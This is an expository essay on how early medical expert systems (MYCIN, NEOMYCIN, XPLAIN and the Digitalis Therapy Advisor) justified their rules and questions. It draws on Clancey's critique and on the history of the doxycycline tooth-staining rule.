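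Clancey's other example concerns a gap in the rules. *Coccidioides*, a fungus from California's San Joaquin Valley, can cause meningitis, and physicians expected to see it in people who had been there. Then cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the valley. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the fungus to the Bay Area. A physician could make sense of these cases by remembering that travel mattered because it exposed people to the fungus. MYCIN did not store that reason, so it could not have adapted.

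### What happened to the rule

Physicians have since faced the tetracycline exception in practice. Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a bacterial disease spread by ticks, can be fatal. The best treatment is doxycycline, a tetracycline. CDC's *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever* recommends it for patients of all ages, including children under 8, and warns that other antibiotics carry a higher risk of death. The American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in 2018 that courses of up to 21 days are safe for children of any age who need the drug.

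The original rule had good evidence behind it. Researchers first described tooth staining from tetracyclines in 1956, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a warning in 1963 (Machuca-Portillo, Suárez-Marchena and colleagues, 2026, *Risk of Permanent Dental Staining Following Exposure to Newer-Generation Tetracycline Derivatives*). Early studies found stained teeth in 23% to 92% of exposed infants and young children. Doxycycline received the same warning when it was introduced, according to *The end of a dogma*, a review of the drug's use against malaria.

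Doxycycline binds less calcium, however. Rajan, Gopal and colleagues (2025), in *Dental safety of short-term doxycycline use in children under 8 years*, give figures of 19% for doxycycline and 39.5% for tetracycline, from a paper of 1969. Anyone who knew the first step of the chain therefore had an early reason to suspect that the rule was too broad. But weaker binding might still have stained teeth, and somebody had to examine the children. Rajan and colleagues found five studies that did so:

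| Reason for treatment | Children given doxycycline | Length of course | Children with stained teeth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Mountain spotted fever, confirmed or suspected | 58 | 7.3 days on average | 0 |
| Rocky Mountain spotted fever | 10 | 7 to 10 days | 0 |
| Suspected infection of the nervous system | 38 | 12.5 days on average | 0 |
| Asthma thought to result from an infection | 31 | 10 days | 0 |
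| Infections in premature infants | 25 | 6 to 17 days | 1 (a milk tooth) |

The first study provides the strongest evidence. The Medical Letter (2016) reports that researchers in that study also examined 213 children from the same Native American reservation who had never taken doxycycline, and found no staining in either group. However, finding no cases among 58 treated children is still compatible with a true rate of about 5%. Rajan and colleagues also report a pooled proportion of adverse events of 0.21, which cannot be the share of children affected because they counted only three children with any dental problem out of 162, or just under 2%.

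Machuca-Portillo and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed children across three studies, one of them on the related drug minocycline. Staining was 0.7 percentage points more common in the exposed children, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 points less common to 2.8 points more. They rate this evidence as low-certainty. In another study they reviewed, parents reported discoloured teeth in 2 of 18 children who had taken doxycycline.

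One source, *Safety profiles of doxycycline, minocycline, and tigecycline in pediatric patients*, does find a strong statistical association between doxycycline and discoloured teeth in children under 8, based on side effects reported to the FDA. But such reports don't count the children who took the drug without side effects, and in these cases nobody knew how long treatment had lasted or whether the stains were permanent. The dental examinations are better evidence, though there are few of them.

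Physicians now have two reasons to depart from the old rule. The infection is worse than stained teeth, which would be true even if doxycycline did stain them, and short courses probably do not stain them. The second reason applies only to short courses. The CDC malaria report advised against doxycycline for children under 8, and people taking a drug to prevent malaria may need it for weeks or months. A physician can tell which reason applies to a patient only by knowing the steps behind the rule.

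The short version of the rule has persisted. CDC's *Misperceptions Keep Kids from Getting Lifesaving Treatment for Tickborne Diseases* (2015) reported that doctors often avoided doxycycline for young children because of the warning on its label, and that children were five times more likely than adults to die from diseases such as Rocky Mountain spotted fever. The label already allowed doxycycline for these infections, as CDC notes elsewhere, but many physicians still followed the prohibition. Nobody has shown how many deaths this caused, but Clancey's argument would lead us to expect this kind of mistake.

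### Four kinds of reason

Not every rule has a chain like this behind it. Clancey sorted the justifications for MYCIN's rules into four kinds:

- Identification rules classify something by its properties. A gram-negative rod that cannot grow in oxygen, for example, may belong to the genus *Bacteroides* (0.6).
- Causal rules connect a disease with its symptoms, or with an earlier problem that made it possible. The tetracycline rule is causal too, since it depends on what the drug does to teeth.
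- World fact rules use common knowledge, such as that a male patient is not pregnant.
- Domain fact rules follow from medical definitions. If a patient swallows a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the patient has not received it adequately, because "adequately" means that enough of the drug reaches the body.

Clancey thought that only causal rules needed much explaining. For the rest, it was enough to name the definition, property or everyday fact behind the rule. That is plainly enough when a rule is true by definition or nobody would dispute it, as with pregnancy and drug absorption, but it is less convincing for some of his other examples. One everyday fact was that a young man might be a military recruit living in crowded quarters, where disease spreads easily. How likely that is depends on the country and the decade. Another rule considered alcoholism only in patients over 17, and Clancey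 himself remarks that this assumption is not certain. The *Bacteroides* rule is about the properties of a class, but a physician could still ask where the 0.6 came from.

Causal rules differ in how fully anyone could justify them. Clancey borrows a scale from Szolovits and Pauker, two researchers in medical computing. At the bottom are correlations that nobody can explain. In the middle are complications, where physicians know that one thing leads to another but not under exactly what conditions. At the top are processes that science understands well. Most of MYCIN's causal rules concerned complications, so even a program that stored everything known about them would have left many of its explanations incomplete.

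### Rules 343 and 395

MYCIN could not even tell a physician which kind of reason a rule had. In a consultation that Clancey prints, question 23 asks whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician types WHY three times, and MYCIN displays three rules:

- Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, then Smith is definitely (1.0) not immunosuppressed.
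- Rule 395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, then Smith has definitely (1.0) not received corticosteroids.
- Rule 543: if Smith has bacterial meningitis and is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4) and two other organisms, provided the case has only circumstantial evidence.

Rules 343 and 395 look alike but have different grounds. Rule 343 follows from the meaning of its terms, since immunosuppression, a weakened immune system, is one way of being a compromised host. Rule 395 depends on cause and effect, since corticosteroids suppress the immune system and a patient whose immune system is normal has presumably not taken them. That inference is safe only if the drugs always have this effect and the physician always notices it. It could fail for a patient who had just started on a low dose.

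When the physician answers no to question 23, MYCIN concludes that Smith has not received corticosteroids, without asking about them directly. Rule 543 then fails and contributes no evidence for *E. coli*. If the physician asks how MYCIN reached its conclusion about the steroids, it cites Rule 395 and question 23. The physician can see that the program inferred the answer, but both links in the inference have the same certainty factor, 1.0, and nothing marks the second as doubtful. MYCIN's rule language could not label a link as a cause, a definition or anything else.

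The rules also left out the concepts that explain their links. One rule goes directly from a low white blood cell count to *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. Clancey supplies the missing steps. A low count means leukopenia, a shortage of white cells, which is a form of immunosuppression. That makes the patient a compromised host, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. These bacteria include the gram-negative rods, a group to which all three organisms belong. MYCIN's knowledge base had no entry for leukopenia and did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

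### Reasons inside the numbers

Certainty factors also hid reasons, because many of them combined the likelihood of a disease with the danger of missing it. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives the example of *Pseudomonas* in burned patients. Several other organisms also infect these patients, but *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight to make sure that MYCIN considered it. Yu's paragraph for Rule 578 fits this account, since it lists *Klebsiella* and staphylococci among the common organisms in burns and ends by noting that *Pseudomonas* infections are frequently fatal.

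Some invented figures show how a reader could go wrong. Suppose *Pseudomonas* causes 5% of bacterial meningitis in general and 20% in burned patients. By the probability formula for certainty factors, the strength of the evidence from a burn would be

(0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.16.

That is below MYCIN's threshold of 0.2, so on this evidence alone the program could have ignored a lethal organism. An expert who wanted to prevent that might write 0.5 instead. But a physician who took 0.5 as a pure measure of likelihood would work back to a probability of 52.5%, and would think the rule badly wrong if they knew the true figure was 20%. The physician and the expert might agree completely about the facts and the danger, but they could not learn this from the trace.

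The certainty factors could also reflect how sure the expert was of the rule. A factor of 0.2 might mean that the evidence raised the probability by a fairly precise 20%, or that the expert suspected some connection but was only 20% certain of it. Other factors, such as those relating a patient's age to the cause of meningitis, came from published statistics. The display did not show which kind of number a rule carried. The formal definition does not help much either, because *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors (1985)* shows that it is inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined the numbers.

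Members of the project argued about this by email in 1976. Jan Aikins passed on a Stanford professor's warning that specialists on the East Coast would probably disagree with Stanford's numbers, and worried that defining the numbers strictly would invite such disputes. Yu welcomed the disputes because lives were at stake, and wrote that if another physician had data against a certainty factor, "then we had better know about it". But a critic with data on how often an organism occurs can challenge only the part of a certainty factor that measures likelihood, and nobody had recorded how large that part was.

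A good reply to all this is that the exact numbers seldom affected treatment. In 1979, Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases from the blinded evaluation after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. With only four sizes (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), the list of organisms changed in five cases and the treatment in one. With only three (0, 0.5 and 1), the organisms changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. One drug often covers many organisms, so MYCIN could change its diagnosis and still prescribe the same treatment.

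A physician therefore had little reason to worry about whether a 0.7 should have been a 0.8. Rounding is a limited test, though, because it moves some numbers up and others down. Removing the allowance for danger would lower the factors for the most dangerous organisms in particular, but nobody tried that.

### How much justification is enough

The third premise, that physicians sometimes need grounds for a rule, is the easiest to dispute. MYCIN was for physicians, who may already know why a rule is right. A paediatrician who sees the tetracycline rule will probably think at once of the drug's effect on teeth. The builders accepted that the lack of support knowledge was most harmful in teaching, and Clancey developed his critique while trying to teach. Practising physicians did not necessarily lack everything that students lacked.

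However, MYCIN could most help physicians who were not specialists in infection, many of whom prescribed antibiotics badly. They would have known only some of the rules. The doxycycline case suggests that knowing a rule offers limited protection against error, since the physicians who withheld the drug knew the rule about teeth.

Another objection is that physicians often cannot justify the rules they follow themselves. Clancey found this when he asked them. Many could not say why a rule was correct, and others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. People in the field called rules like MYCIN's compiled knowledge, as though experts had worked through the full reasoning and then shortened it. Clancey thought this was mostly wrong. The rules were habits of thought that had proved useful in ordinary cases, and an expert might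 never have learned the causes behind them. (He later came to doubt that a listing of rules amounted to knowledge at all.)

Even a respected consultant sometimes cannot say why a rule holds, but Clancey describes occasions when experts do turn to causes. One is a surprising finding. If *Streptococcus viridans*, which normally lives in the mouth, turns up in the heart, a physician asks how it got there and whether the patient has had dental work recently. Another is checking a diagnosis, such as by confirming that bacteria in the blood could have come from the patient's pneumonia. Experts use the short rules for routine work and turn to causes when something does not fit, as is often the case when a physician doubts a program's advice.

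Clancey wanted to store the reasons for MYCIN's short rules alongside them, not replace the rules with causal ones. Physicians usually cannot observe the steps by which an organism enters the body and spreads. They infer the route from the diagnosis, so a program that had to establish each step first would often be unable to continue.

It is also hard to know where a justification should end. Each step in the tetracycline chain can be questioned in turn, which soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey says an explanation can stop when it reaches something the listener already accepts. Most people are satisfied to hear that the drug discolours teeth, and nobody asks why a child would want to avoid that.

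Clancey wrote a small program to test this idea on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a standard story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. One rule took alcoholism as evidence for *Diplococcus*, a bacterium now known as *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The program's explanation was that alcoholics can breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, and that their defences are weak. The reader had to supply the rest, including that the organism commonly lives in the mouth and throat and travels in the blood from the lungs to the brain's membranes. A medical student could probably do that, though Clancey reports no trial of the program with students.

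Clancey's stopping point works well for understanding, which was his main concern. He used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, but added that he meant making a rule clear more than "vindicating" it, or showing it to be right. An explanation can make a rule clear without showing that it is right. For example, generations of medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Clancey knew that research had discredited this explanation, but he still considered it useful because it helped students remember a correct rule.

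A physician deciding whether to trust a rule needs more than a satisfying explanation. The glucose explanation is easy to follow, but it is false, so it gives no good reason to believe the rule and could mislead anyone who used it to work out when the rule might fail. The explanation about calcium and teeth was true of tetracycline, and for decades physicians accepted it for doxycycline too. They learned that it probably does not hold for short courses of doxycycline only after researchers examined the teeth of children who had taken it.

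## Why MYCIN could not explain the order of its questions

Physicians could also wonder why MYCIN asked its questions in the order it did. In one consultation that Clancey prints, the program asked these nine questions in a row:

| Question | Subject | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Any surgery | Yes |
| 32 | Neurosurgery | No |
| 33 | Living in a crowded environment | No |
| 34 | Recent history of alcoholism | No |
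| 35 | Meningitis acquired in hospital | Yes |
| 36 | Epiglottitis (a throat infection) | No |
| 37 | Otitis media (a middle ear infection) | No |
| 38 | Removal of the spleen | No |
| 39 | Burns | Yes |

Alcoholism and the loss of the spleen both point to the same organism, the pneumococcus, but MYCIN asked three other questions between them. It also didn't ask about the patient's burns until question 39, though a physician would probably have mentioned them at the start. If the physician typed WHY at that question, the program could display Rule 578, which links burns to *Pseudomonas*. The rule shows that burns matter to the diagnosis, but not why MYCIN asked about them so late.

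Clancey uses the term "strategic knowledge" for the plan for choosing which hypothesis or question to take up next. One such plan is to consider the common causes of a disease before the unusual ones. A program can follow this plan only if somebody has sorted the causes into common and unusual. Such classifications of findings and diseases are structural knowledge.

The justification of a rule differs from both structural knowledge and strategy. The justification of Rule 543, which links corticosteroids to *E. coli* and two other organisms, is that steroids weaken the body's defences against bacteria that normally live in it. The structural knowledge is that steroids are one of several things that make a patient a compromised host, and that gram-negative rods like these three are unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. The strategy is to ask, once bacterial meningitis is the working hypothesis,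 whether anything about the patient makes unusual causes more likely. A physician could accept the justification and still not know why MYCIN asked about steroids when it did.

### The five clauses of Rule 535

Rule 535, which Clancey calls the alcoholic rule, gives evidence for the pneumococcus (0.3) and *E. coli* (0.2). It has five conditions, which do three different jobs:

| Clause | Job |
|---|---|
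| 1. The infection is meningitis | Sets the context |
| 2. Only circumstantial evidence is available | Sets the context |
| 3. The meningitis is bacterial | Sets the context |
| 4. The patient is over 17 | Prevents a needless question |
| 5. The patient is an alcoholic | Carries the medical evidence |

The context clauses specify when the rule is relevant. Circumstantial evidence means facts about the patient's history and circumstances, as opposed to physical evidence such as organisms seen in the laboratory. If the laboratory has seen organisms, a companion rule still counts alcoholism but gives it less weight. Clancey and Letsinger report 40 such pairs of rules in *NEOMYCIN*. The builders wrote all 40 pairs on the principle that circumstantial evidence still counts, but for less, when there is also physical evidence, and they did not state this principle anywhere.

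Clancey calls the age clause a screening clause. It stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. MYCIN checks the clauses in order, so the age clause works only if it comes before the one about alcoholism. Swapping the two would not change the rule's conclusion about any patient, but MYCIN would then ask about alcoholism even when the patient is six years old.

A physician who typed WHY at question 34 would see all five clauses of the rule in the same form. MYCIN separated the conditions it had already established from the one it was checking, but this showed only its progress through the rule. "Over 17" would appear with "bacterial" among the established conditions, as if it were also medical evidence. The physician might conclude that pneumococcal meningitis is mainly a disease of adults, which the rule's author never meant to suggest.

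An extra clause can also be medically important. Under one rule, a rash of tiny spots is evidence for *Neisseria* unless the patient has leukaemia, which could cause the rash by itself. In the display, the leukaemia clause looks just like the one about age. When Clancey wrote his program to explain the meningitis rules, he had to specify which clauses set the context and which screened out questions so that the program could ignore them, which left one clause in the vast majority of rules.

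### Rules in numerical order

Nobody chose the order of MYCIN's rules, although whoever wrote a rule chose the order of its clauses. To find the organisms causing a case of meningitis, MYCIN collected every rule that could help and tried them in numerical order, which followed the order in which people had entered them into the system. It asked about crowding before alcoholism because the crowding rule was number 533 and the alcoholism rule was number 535. It asked about burns later because Yu's rule was number 578. In the report version of this analysis, Clancey calls the order of the rules "fixed, but completely arbitrary".

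There was no medical reason for the order in which MYCIN tried the relevant rules, so no explanation facility could have given one. The order did not affect the diagnosis, since MYCIN tried every relevant rule and its formula for supporting evidence gives the same total in any order. But it made a consultation harder to follow. Clancey and Letsinger observe that the questions seemed to skip randomly from one hypothesis to another.

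### The plan hidden in the clauses

At a higher level, MYCIN's questions did follow a plan. Rule 092, the rule for the whole consultation, requires the program to gather information about cultures and current treatment, determine whether any organisms growing in the cultures need treatment, and consider circumstantial evidence for other organisms. These three conditions are steps in a procedure, and their order matters, even though they look like logical conditions. The third step leads to rules such as 535, whose context clauses also impose an order.

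Clancey traced the order in which the program settled its goals. It first determined whether there was an infection and, if so, which one. It then checked whether any cultures were contaminated, whether the growth in the others was significant, and which organisms were present. Next, it used circumstantial evidence to establish that the infection was meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and finally which bacteria to treat. In both parts, the program worked from the general to the particular.

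A physician would probably find this plan sensible, but MYCIN could not describe it. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) gives an example in which a user asks WHY about crowded living conditions. MYCIN displays Rule 533, which lists "meningitis" before "bacterial", but cannot explain why it had to establish them in that order. The program lacked the strategy, and its knowledge base also lacked the structural knowledge that bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis.

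Some rules contained a different kind of strategy. Rule 086 applied when MYCIN had not determined whether an organism needed oxygen and the culture was more than two days old. It gave equal evidence (0.5) for two types of organism that can take a long time to grow. The program always tried this rule after the ordinary ones, in case they had not settled the question. Clancey saw it as a case of the general principle that when nothing has been observed, one should consider causes that leave no visible signs. He doubted that teachers needed to state such principles, since most were either common sense or hard to think about without an example.

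### Davis's meta-rules

Davis had already given MYCIN a way to choose the order of its rules. In *Meta-Level Knowledge*, Davis and Buchanan describe meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. Before MYCIN tried the rules for a goal, it checked for meta-rules attached to that goal and used them to reorder or shorten the list.

Meta-rules concern whether a rule is worth trying yet, which is separate from whether it is true. *Meta-Rules* (Davis, 1980) gives the example of a ten-year-old with sudden abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting. The cause could be acute intermittent porphyria, a metabolic disorder that is rare in children and takes a lot of work to diagnose, so a physician would first investigate likelier causes such as appendicitis. If a programmer added an age limit to the porphyria rule to get the same order, the program could never diagnose the disease in a child. A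 meta-rule can postpone the porphyria rule and still leave it available.

Davis extended the explanation facility to cover meta-rules, so MYCIN could show why it tried some rules before others. However, he fully specified only about a dozen meta-rules, and MYCIN had little need for them because it was still small enough to try every rule.

Clancey's objection would apply however many meta-rules there were. Meta-Rule 002, which concerns pelvic abscesses, gives suggestive evidence (0.4) for trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods. This order follows from the principle of considering common causes first, because Enterobacteriaceae cause pelvic infections more often than gram-positive rods do. The meta-rule includes neither the principle nor the medical fact, so if MYCIN displayed it, a physician would learn which rules came first but would still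 have to work out why.

### How NEOMYCIN stated its strategy

Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as NEOMYCIN, a program intended to support teaching. They separated the medical facts from the diagnostic strategy and wrote the strategy in general terms. To do this, they spent many hours with the people who had written the rules, working out what each part was for. Clancey (1983) argues in *The Advantages of Abstract Control Knowledge in Expert System Design* that this separation makes a program's design more transparent and easier to explain.

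One of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules directs the program to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. It comes after the meta-rule for common causes. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the causes labelled "unusual" and finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*. The same meta-rule would work for any disease with causes labelled this way. By 1983, NEOMYCIN had 74 meta-rules organised into 30 tasks, and none of them mentioned medicine.

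NEOMYCIN also kept a list of its current hypotheses and used it to choose questions. In one sample case, it needed to determine whether the patient had leukaemia, which would increase the risk of a fungal meningitis. It first asked whether the patient was a compromised host, because a "no" would have ruled out leukaemia as well. The physician answered "yes", so NEOMYCIN asked whether the patient was immunosuppressed, and the physician replied that the patient had leukaemia. In early runs, NEOMYCIN asked fewer questions than MYCIN and produced comparable results.

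Hasling and colleagues print explanations from a NEOMYCIN consultation about Mary, a 42-year-old with a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. Question 4 is whether she has a fever. When the user types WHY, the program responds that it is trying to decide whether Mary has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. Question 17 is whether she has been in hospital recently. Here the program responds that it is trying to "round out the diagnostic information" by looking generally into her medical history, and that some useful general questions remain.

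The user then asks HOW the program is developing its list of possible diagnoses. NEOMYCIN replies that it has formed a general idea of the problem, refined the possibilities through specific questions, and is now asking general questions to fill in the remaining information. This answer, which MYCIN could not have given, tells the user what stage the diagnosis has reached and why a question with no obvious link to any one disease is worth asking.

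NEOMYCIN produced these answers much as MYCIN did. WHY reported the condition that had allowed a meta-rule to run, and HOW reported what the meta-rules for a task had done. The program filled in case details from its record of the consultation, but users could ask for the general version instead.

The method could also produce tedious answers. When the user asks HOW NEOMYCIN is deciding whether Mary has tuberculosis, the program uses four of the eight lines in its reply to report that it has given, or will give, thorough consideration to any recent findings. The program also could not justify its strategy. Hasling and colleagues left for future work the questions of why the meta-rules came in a particular order and why anyone should accept them. NEOMYCIN therefore could not explain to a physician why common causes should come first, just as MYCIN could not explain why steroids suggest *E.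 coli*.

### Whether a practising physician needs this

Students have the clearest need for strategic explanations, because they have to diagnose the next patient themselves, and a list of rules does not teach them where to begin. But Hasling and colleagues report that users in their trials had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of strategy, so students need to learn some medicine first. They give no details of the trials. Only a later experiment compared strategic explanations directly with traces and justifications.

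Physicians who have taken medical histories for years hardly need a program to explain that general questions come before specific ones. With a sick patient waiting and dozens of questions to answer, a physician may want only the recommendation and the main evidence for it. Asking questions in a better order would probably help this physician more than explaining a bad order, and asking fewer questions would help even more.

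Physicians have reason to care whether the program considered the right alternatives. MYCIN assumed from the start that infection was the problem. Clancey and Letsinger point out that it had no knowledge of other causes of the patient's symptoms and relied on the user to have already thought of meningitis. If a tumour was causing a headache and stiff neck, the advice could be wrong even if every rule in the trace was sound. Someone who knew the program's plan could see that it had never considered a tumour. NEOMYCIN, by contrast, included broad categories for cancers and toxic problems.

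A list of the diagnoses considered would reveal the same omission, and physicians could read it faster than an account of strategy. NEOMYCIN let users ask for its current hypotheses. But such a list would not explain why a diagnosis was missing, which matters more for NEOMYCIN than for MYCIN. MYCIN tried every rule it had for a goal, so the order of its questions left nothing out. NEOMYCIN used circumstantial evidence only for hypotheses already on its list and for more specific forms of them, so it could miss evidence for a disease that never made the list. A physician would need to know something of the strategy to tell whether the program had ruled out a disease or never considered it.

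## Programs built to give the medical reasons behind their advice

NEOMYCIN could describe its diagnostic strategy, but a physician who doubts a recommended dose needs a medical reason. In 1981 Swartout described XPLAIN, a program designed to supply such reasons. Programmers usually leave these reasons out of the code, so Swartout gave a computer the medical facts, had it write the program, and kept a record of which facts led to each step.

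### The Digitalis Therapy Advisor

XPLAIN's test case was advice about digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat and steadies some irregular rhythms. In 1981 it was among the most commonly used drugs in the United States. The dose is easy to misjudge because the useful amount is close to the poisonous one, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and patients differ widely in how they react. Some patients are more sensitive because their blood contains too little potassium or too much calcium, or because their heart muscle is damaged.

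Gorry, who had called in 1973 for programs that could explain their actions, built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor at M.I.T. with Pauker and Silverman. The program lowered the planned dose when it found certain conditions in the patient. It then prompted the physician to consult it again after the patient had taken some of the drug, so that it could adjust the dose to the response. *A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (Swartout, 1977) describes a version written in OWL, a programming language based on English. This version could explain both its general methods and how it had applied them to a patient.

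The program translated its bookkeeping into explanations along with the medicine. For a patient with myxoedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, one explanation lists four actions. Three add the condition to an internal list or remove it from one. The fourth sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and the physician has to work out that this lowers the dose. Swartout thought the bookkeeping steps were more likely to confuse physicians than help them.

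### How XPLAIN wrote a program

XPLAIN kept its medical facts in a domain model, a network of causes and effects. The part that matters for potassium has four links:

- Low potassium increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker.
- High calcium increases automaticity.
- Digitalis increases automaticity.
- Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which the main chambers of the heart quiver instead of pumping.

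Nothing in the model says what a physician should do about any of this. Swartout compares it to the facts that students learn in their first two years of medical school, before they go onto the wards and learn procedures by watching experienced staff. XPLAIN kept procedures separately, as domain principles. The principle for drug poisoning has three parts:

1. The goal is to anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
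2. The domain rationale is a pattern to look for in the model, in which some finding causes a dangerous change that more of the drug would also cause.
3. The prototype method is to reduce the dose if the finding is present and maintain it otherwise.

An automatic programmer, which Swartout called the writer, filled in details that the principle leaves out, such as digitalis and potassium. It began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity. It then searched the domain model for the pattern in the principle. Low potassium and high calcium both matched, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation, as can digitalis. The writer copied the method once for each match, producing one instruction to reduce the dose for low potassium and another for high calcium.

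Each instruction created further goals, such as finding out the patient's potassium level. The writer kept going until it reached operations the computer could carry out directly, such as multiplying two numbers. This produced a tree of goals called the refinement structure. The operations at the ends of its branches made up the working program, and the branches above them recorded where each operation came from. The writer did all this once, before any physician used the program.

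A patient can have low potassium and high calcium together, and neither instruction covers that case. The patient might need one reduction for both conditions or two. The writer treated the choice as another goal and used a further domain principle to settle it. Digitalis requires two reductions, so the writer made the second instruction start from the dose that the first had produced. If each reduction took a quarter off the dose, the patient would receive about 56% of the original dose.

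### Two answers to "why?"

When a physician asked the old Digitalis Advisor why it needed the calcium level, the answer began "MY TOP GOAL IS TO BEGIN THERAPY". The rest of the answer stated that checking sensitivities was one step towards that goal, and that the program was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. This showed where the question came in the program's routine, much as MYCIN's answers to WHY did.

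XPLAIN's version answered the same kind of question about potassium with the causal argument. It replied that it was anticipating digitalis toxicity, because low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation. The program would therefore reduce the dose if it found that potassium was low.

The refinement structure supplied every part of this answer. The opening came from the goal above the current step, the causal argument from the pattern the writer had matched, and the conclusion from the filled-in method. Labels on the method's steps showed which were medical and which were bookkeeping, so the program could leave out the bookkeeping. If the physician then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium. Swartout credits the improvement mainly to the stored record, since the routines that produced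 the English differed little from the old ones.

A physician could also ask XPLAIN about its general policy, which was to check for findings that cause the same danger as digitalis, such as high calcium or low potassium, and to reduce the dose when it found one. The old program had described this method as seven steps, six of which began "I check sensitivity due to". A physician who understood the policy could apply it to a finding the program did not check for, such as another drug that increases automaticity. MYCIN's rules about *Coccidioides* gave physicians no such help when the fungus appeared outside its usual area.

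The printed answers do not justify the size of the dose reduction or give any evidence for the causal links. The old program cut the dose by a quarter for high calcium, and a physician who accepted every link in the argument could still wonder why the cut was not a half. If nobody knew how a finding led to a danger, a programmer could still join the two with a single arrow, and XPLAIN would report that connection in the same way as a well-understood one.

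XPLAIN's automatic programmer had reproduced major parts of the old Digitalis Advisor, but not all of it. Swartout reports no trial of XPLAIN with physicians, and his informal sessions in 1979 used the old program.

### Thyroid function and age

The old program's list of sensitivities included thyroid function and advanced age, but XPLAIN's did not. In a footnote to the reprinted paper, Swartout explains that these two tend to reduce kidney function, so the body gets rid of digitalis more slowly, but they do not make the patient more sensitive to it.

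Both problems may call for less of the drug, but for different reasons. A sensitive patient can react badly to an ordinary amount of digitalis in the body, while a patient with weak kidneys builds up too much of it. A program that lowered the dose for poor kidney function and then lowered it again for age could correct twice for the same problem. Swartout does not report that the old program made this mistake.

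He does not say what prompted the change either, but XPLAIN's design makes such a misclassification hard to overlook. To make the writer treat age as a sensitivity, someone would have to add a causal link from age to a danger that digitalis also causes. In the old program, a programmer only had to write another step that checked for advanced age. Having to state the reason for a step can therefore expose a mistake in it, which helps patients even if no physician asks for an explanation.

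### Whether automatic programming was too hard

Before building XPLAIN, Swartout planned to write the medical program and the record of reasons by hand, because he thought getting a computer to write the program would be much harder. As the work went on, he concluded that representing the medical knowledge was the hard part whether a person or a computer wrote the program. Once the computer had enough knowledge to explain a program from an understanding of it, having it write the program as well took little extra effort.

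He called this a conjecture, and XPLAIN is limited evidence for it. Swartout was recreating parts of a program that already existed, so he knew what the writer should produce. He also set aside several standard problems in automatic programming, including how to choose between ways of carrying out a step and how to recover from a dead end. A program for a new area of medicine could reuse the writer and the English generator, but somebody would have to build a new domain model and new principles. That might be manageable for a drug with a few well-understood interactions, but it would have been much harder for MYCIN, with its hundreds of rules and poorly understood complications.

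### Adding reasons to existing rules

Clancey's demonstration program, which related 40 meningitis rules to the usual course of an infection, took less work to build. It explained MYCIN's rules afterwards without changing them, and it used a single account of infection for all 40.

A rule usually supported only one or two of the steps. A low white cell count, for example, showed only that the patient's defences were weak. The reader had to assume that the organisms already lived in the body and could reach the membranes around the brain. Clancey thought this was why physicians call such facts "predisposing factors".

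Some rules still had more than one clause after the program set aside the context and screening clauses. Clancey found that one of the remaining clauses carried the evidence and the others limited it. For example, a rash of tiny spots suggests *Neisseria*, but a virus is more likely if the patient also has larger purple patches. A head injury points so strongly to organisms from the skin that the patient's age no longer matters. Leaving out these limits would simplify an explanation but hide the cases in which the rule does not apply.

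Other rules needed a different kind of explanation. Rule 500 uses the amount of protein in the spinal fluid to judge the type of meningitis, and divides the possible values into five ranges. Below 41, it gives a weight of 0.7 for a viral infection and 0.5 against a bacterial one. An expert summarised the table for Clancey by saying that low values suggest a virus and values over 100 suggest bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. More generally, the expert said, low protein indicates an acute process and high protein a severe or long-lasting one, because infection of the membranes stimulates the production of protein. The standard course of an infection includes raised protein among its effects, but it does not explain why the amount should differ between viruses and bacteria.

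Clancey's method takes little work because it only requires labelling the facts and clauses in the rules, but it can make an explanation sound more complete than the science behind it. Many of the rules depend on the idea of a compromised host, which Clancey describes as a label for a poorly understood causal pattern. A physician who reads that an alcoholic patient is a compromised host learns which general pattern the rule belongs to, but little about how alcohol weakens the patient's defences. Clancey reports no trial with physicians.

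### Choosing which steps to mention

A program that stores long causal chains can easily give a physician too much detail. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype at Stanford that adjusted its explanations to the user. They illustrated the need for this with examples such as MYCIN's advice to combine carbenicillin with a second antibiotic against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The two drugs work better together than either does alone, but MYCIN's rule does not include this reason. An expert would already know it, but a novice might wonder why one drug was not enough.

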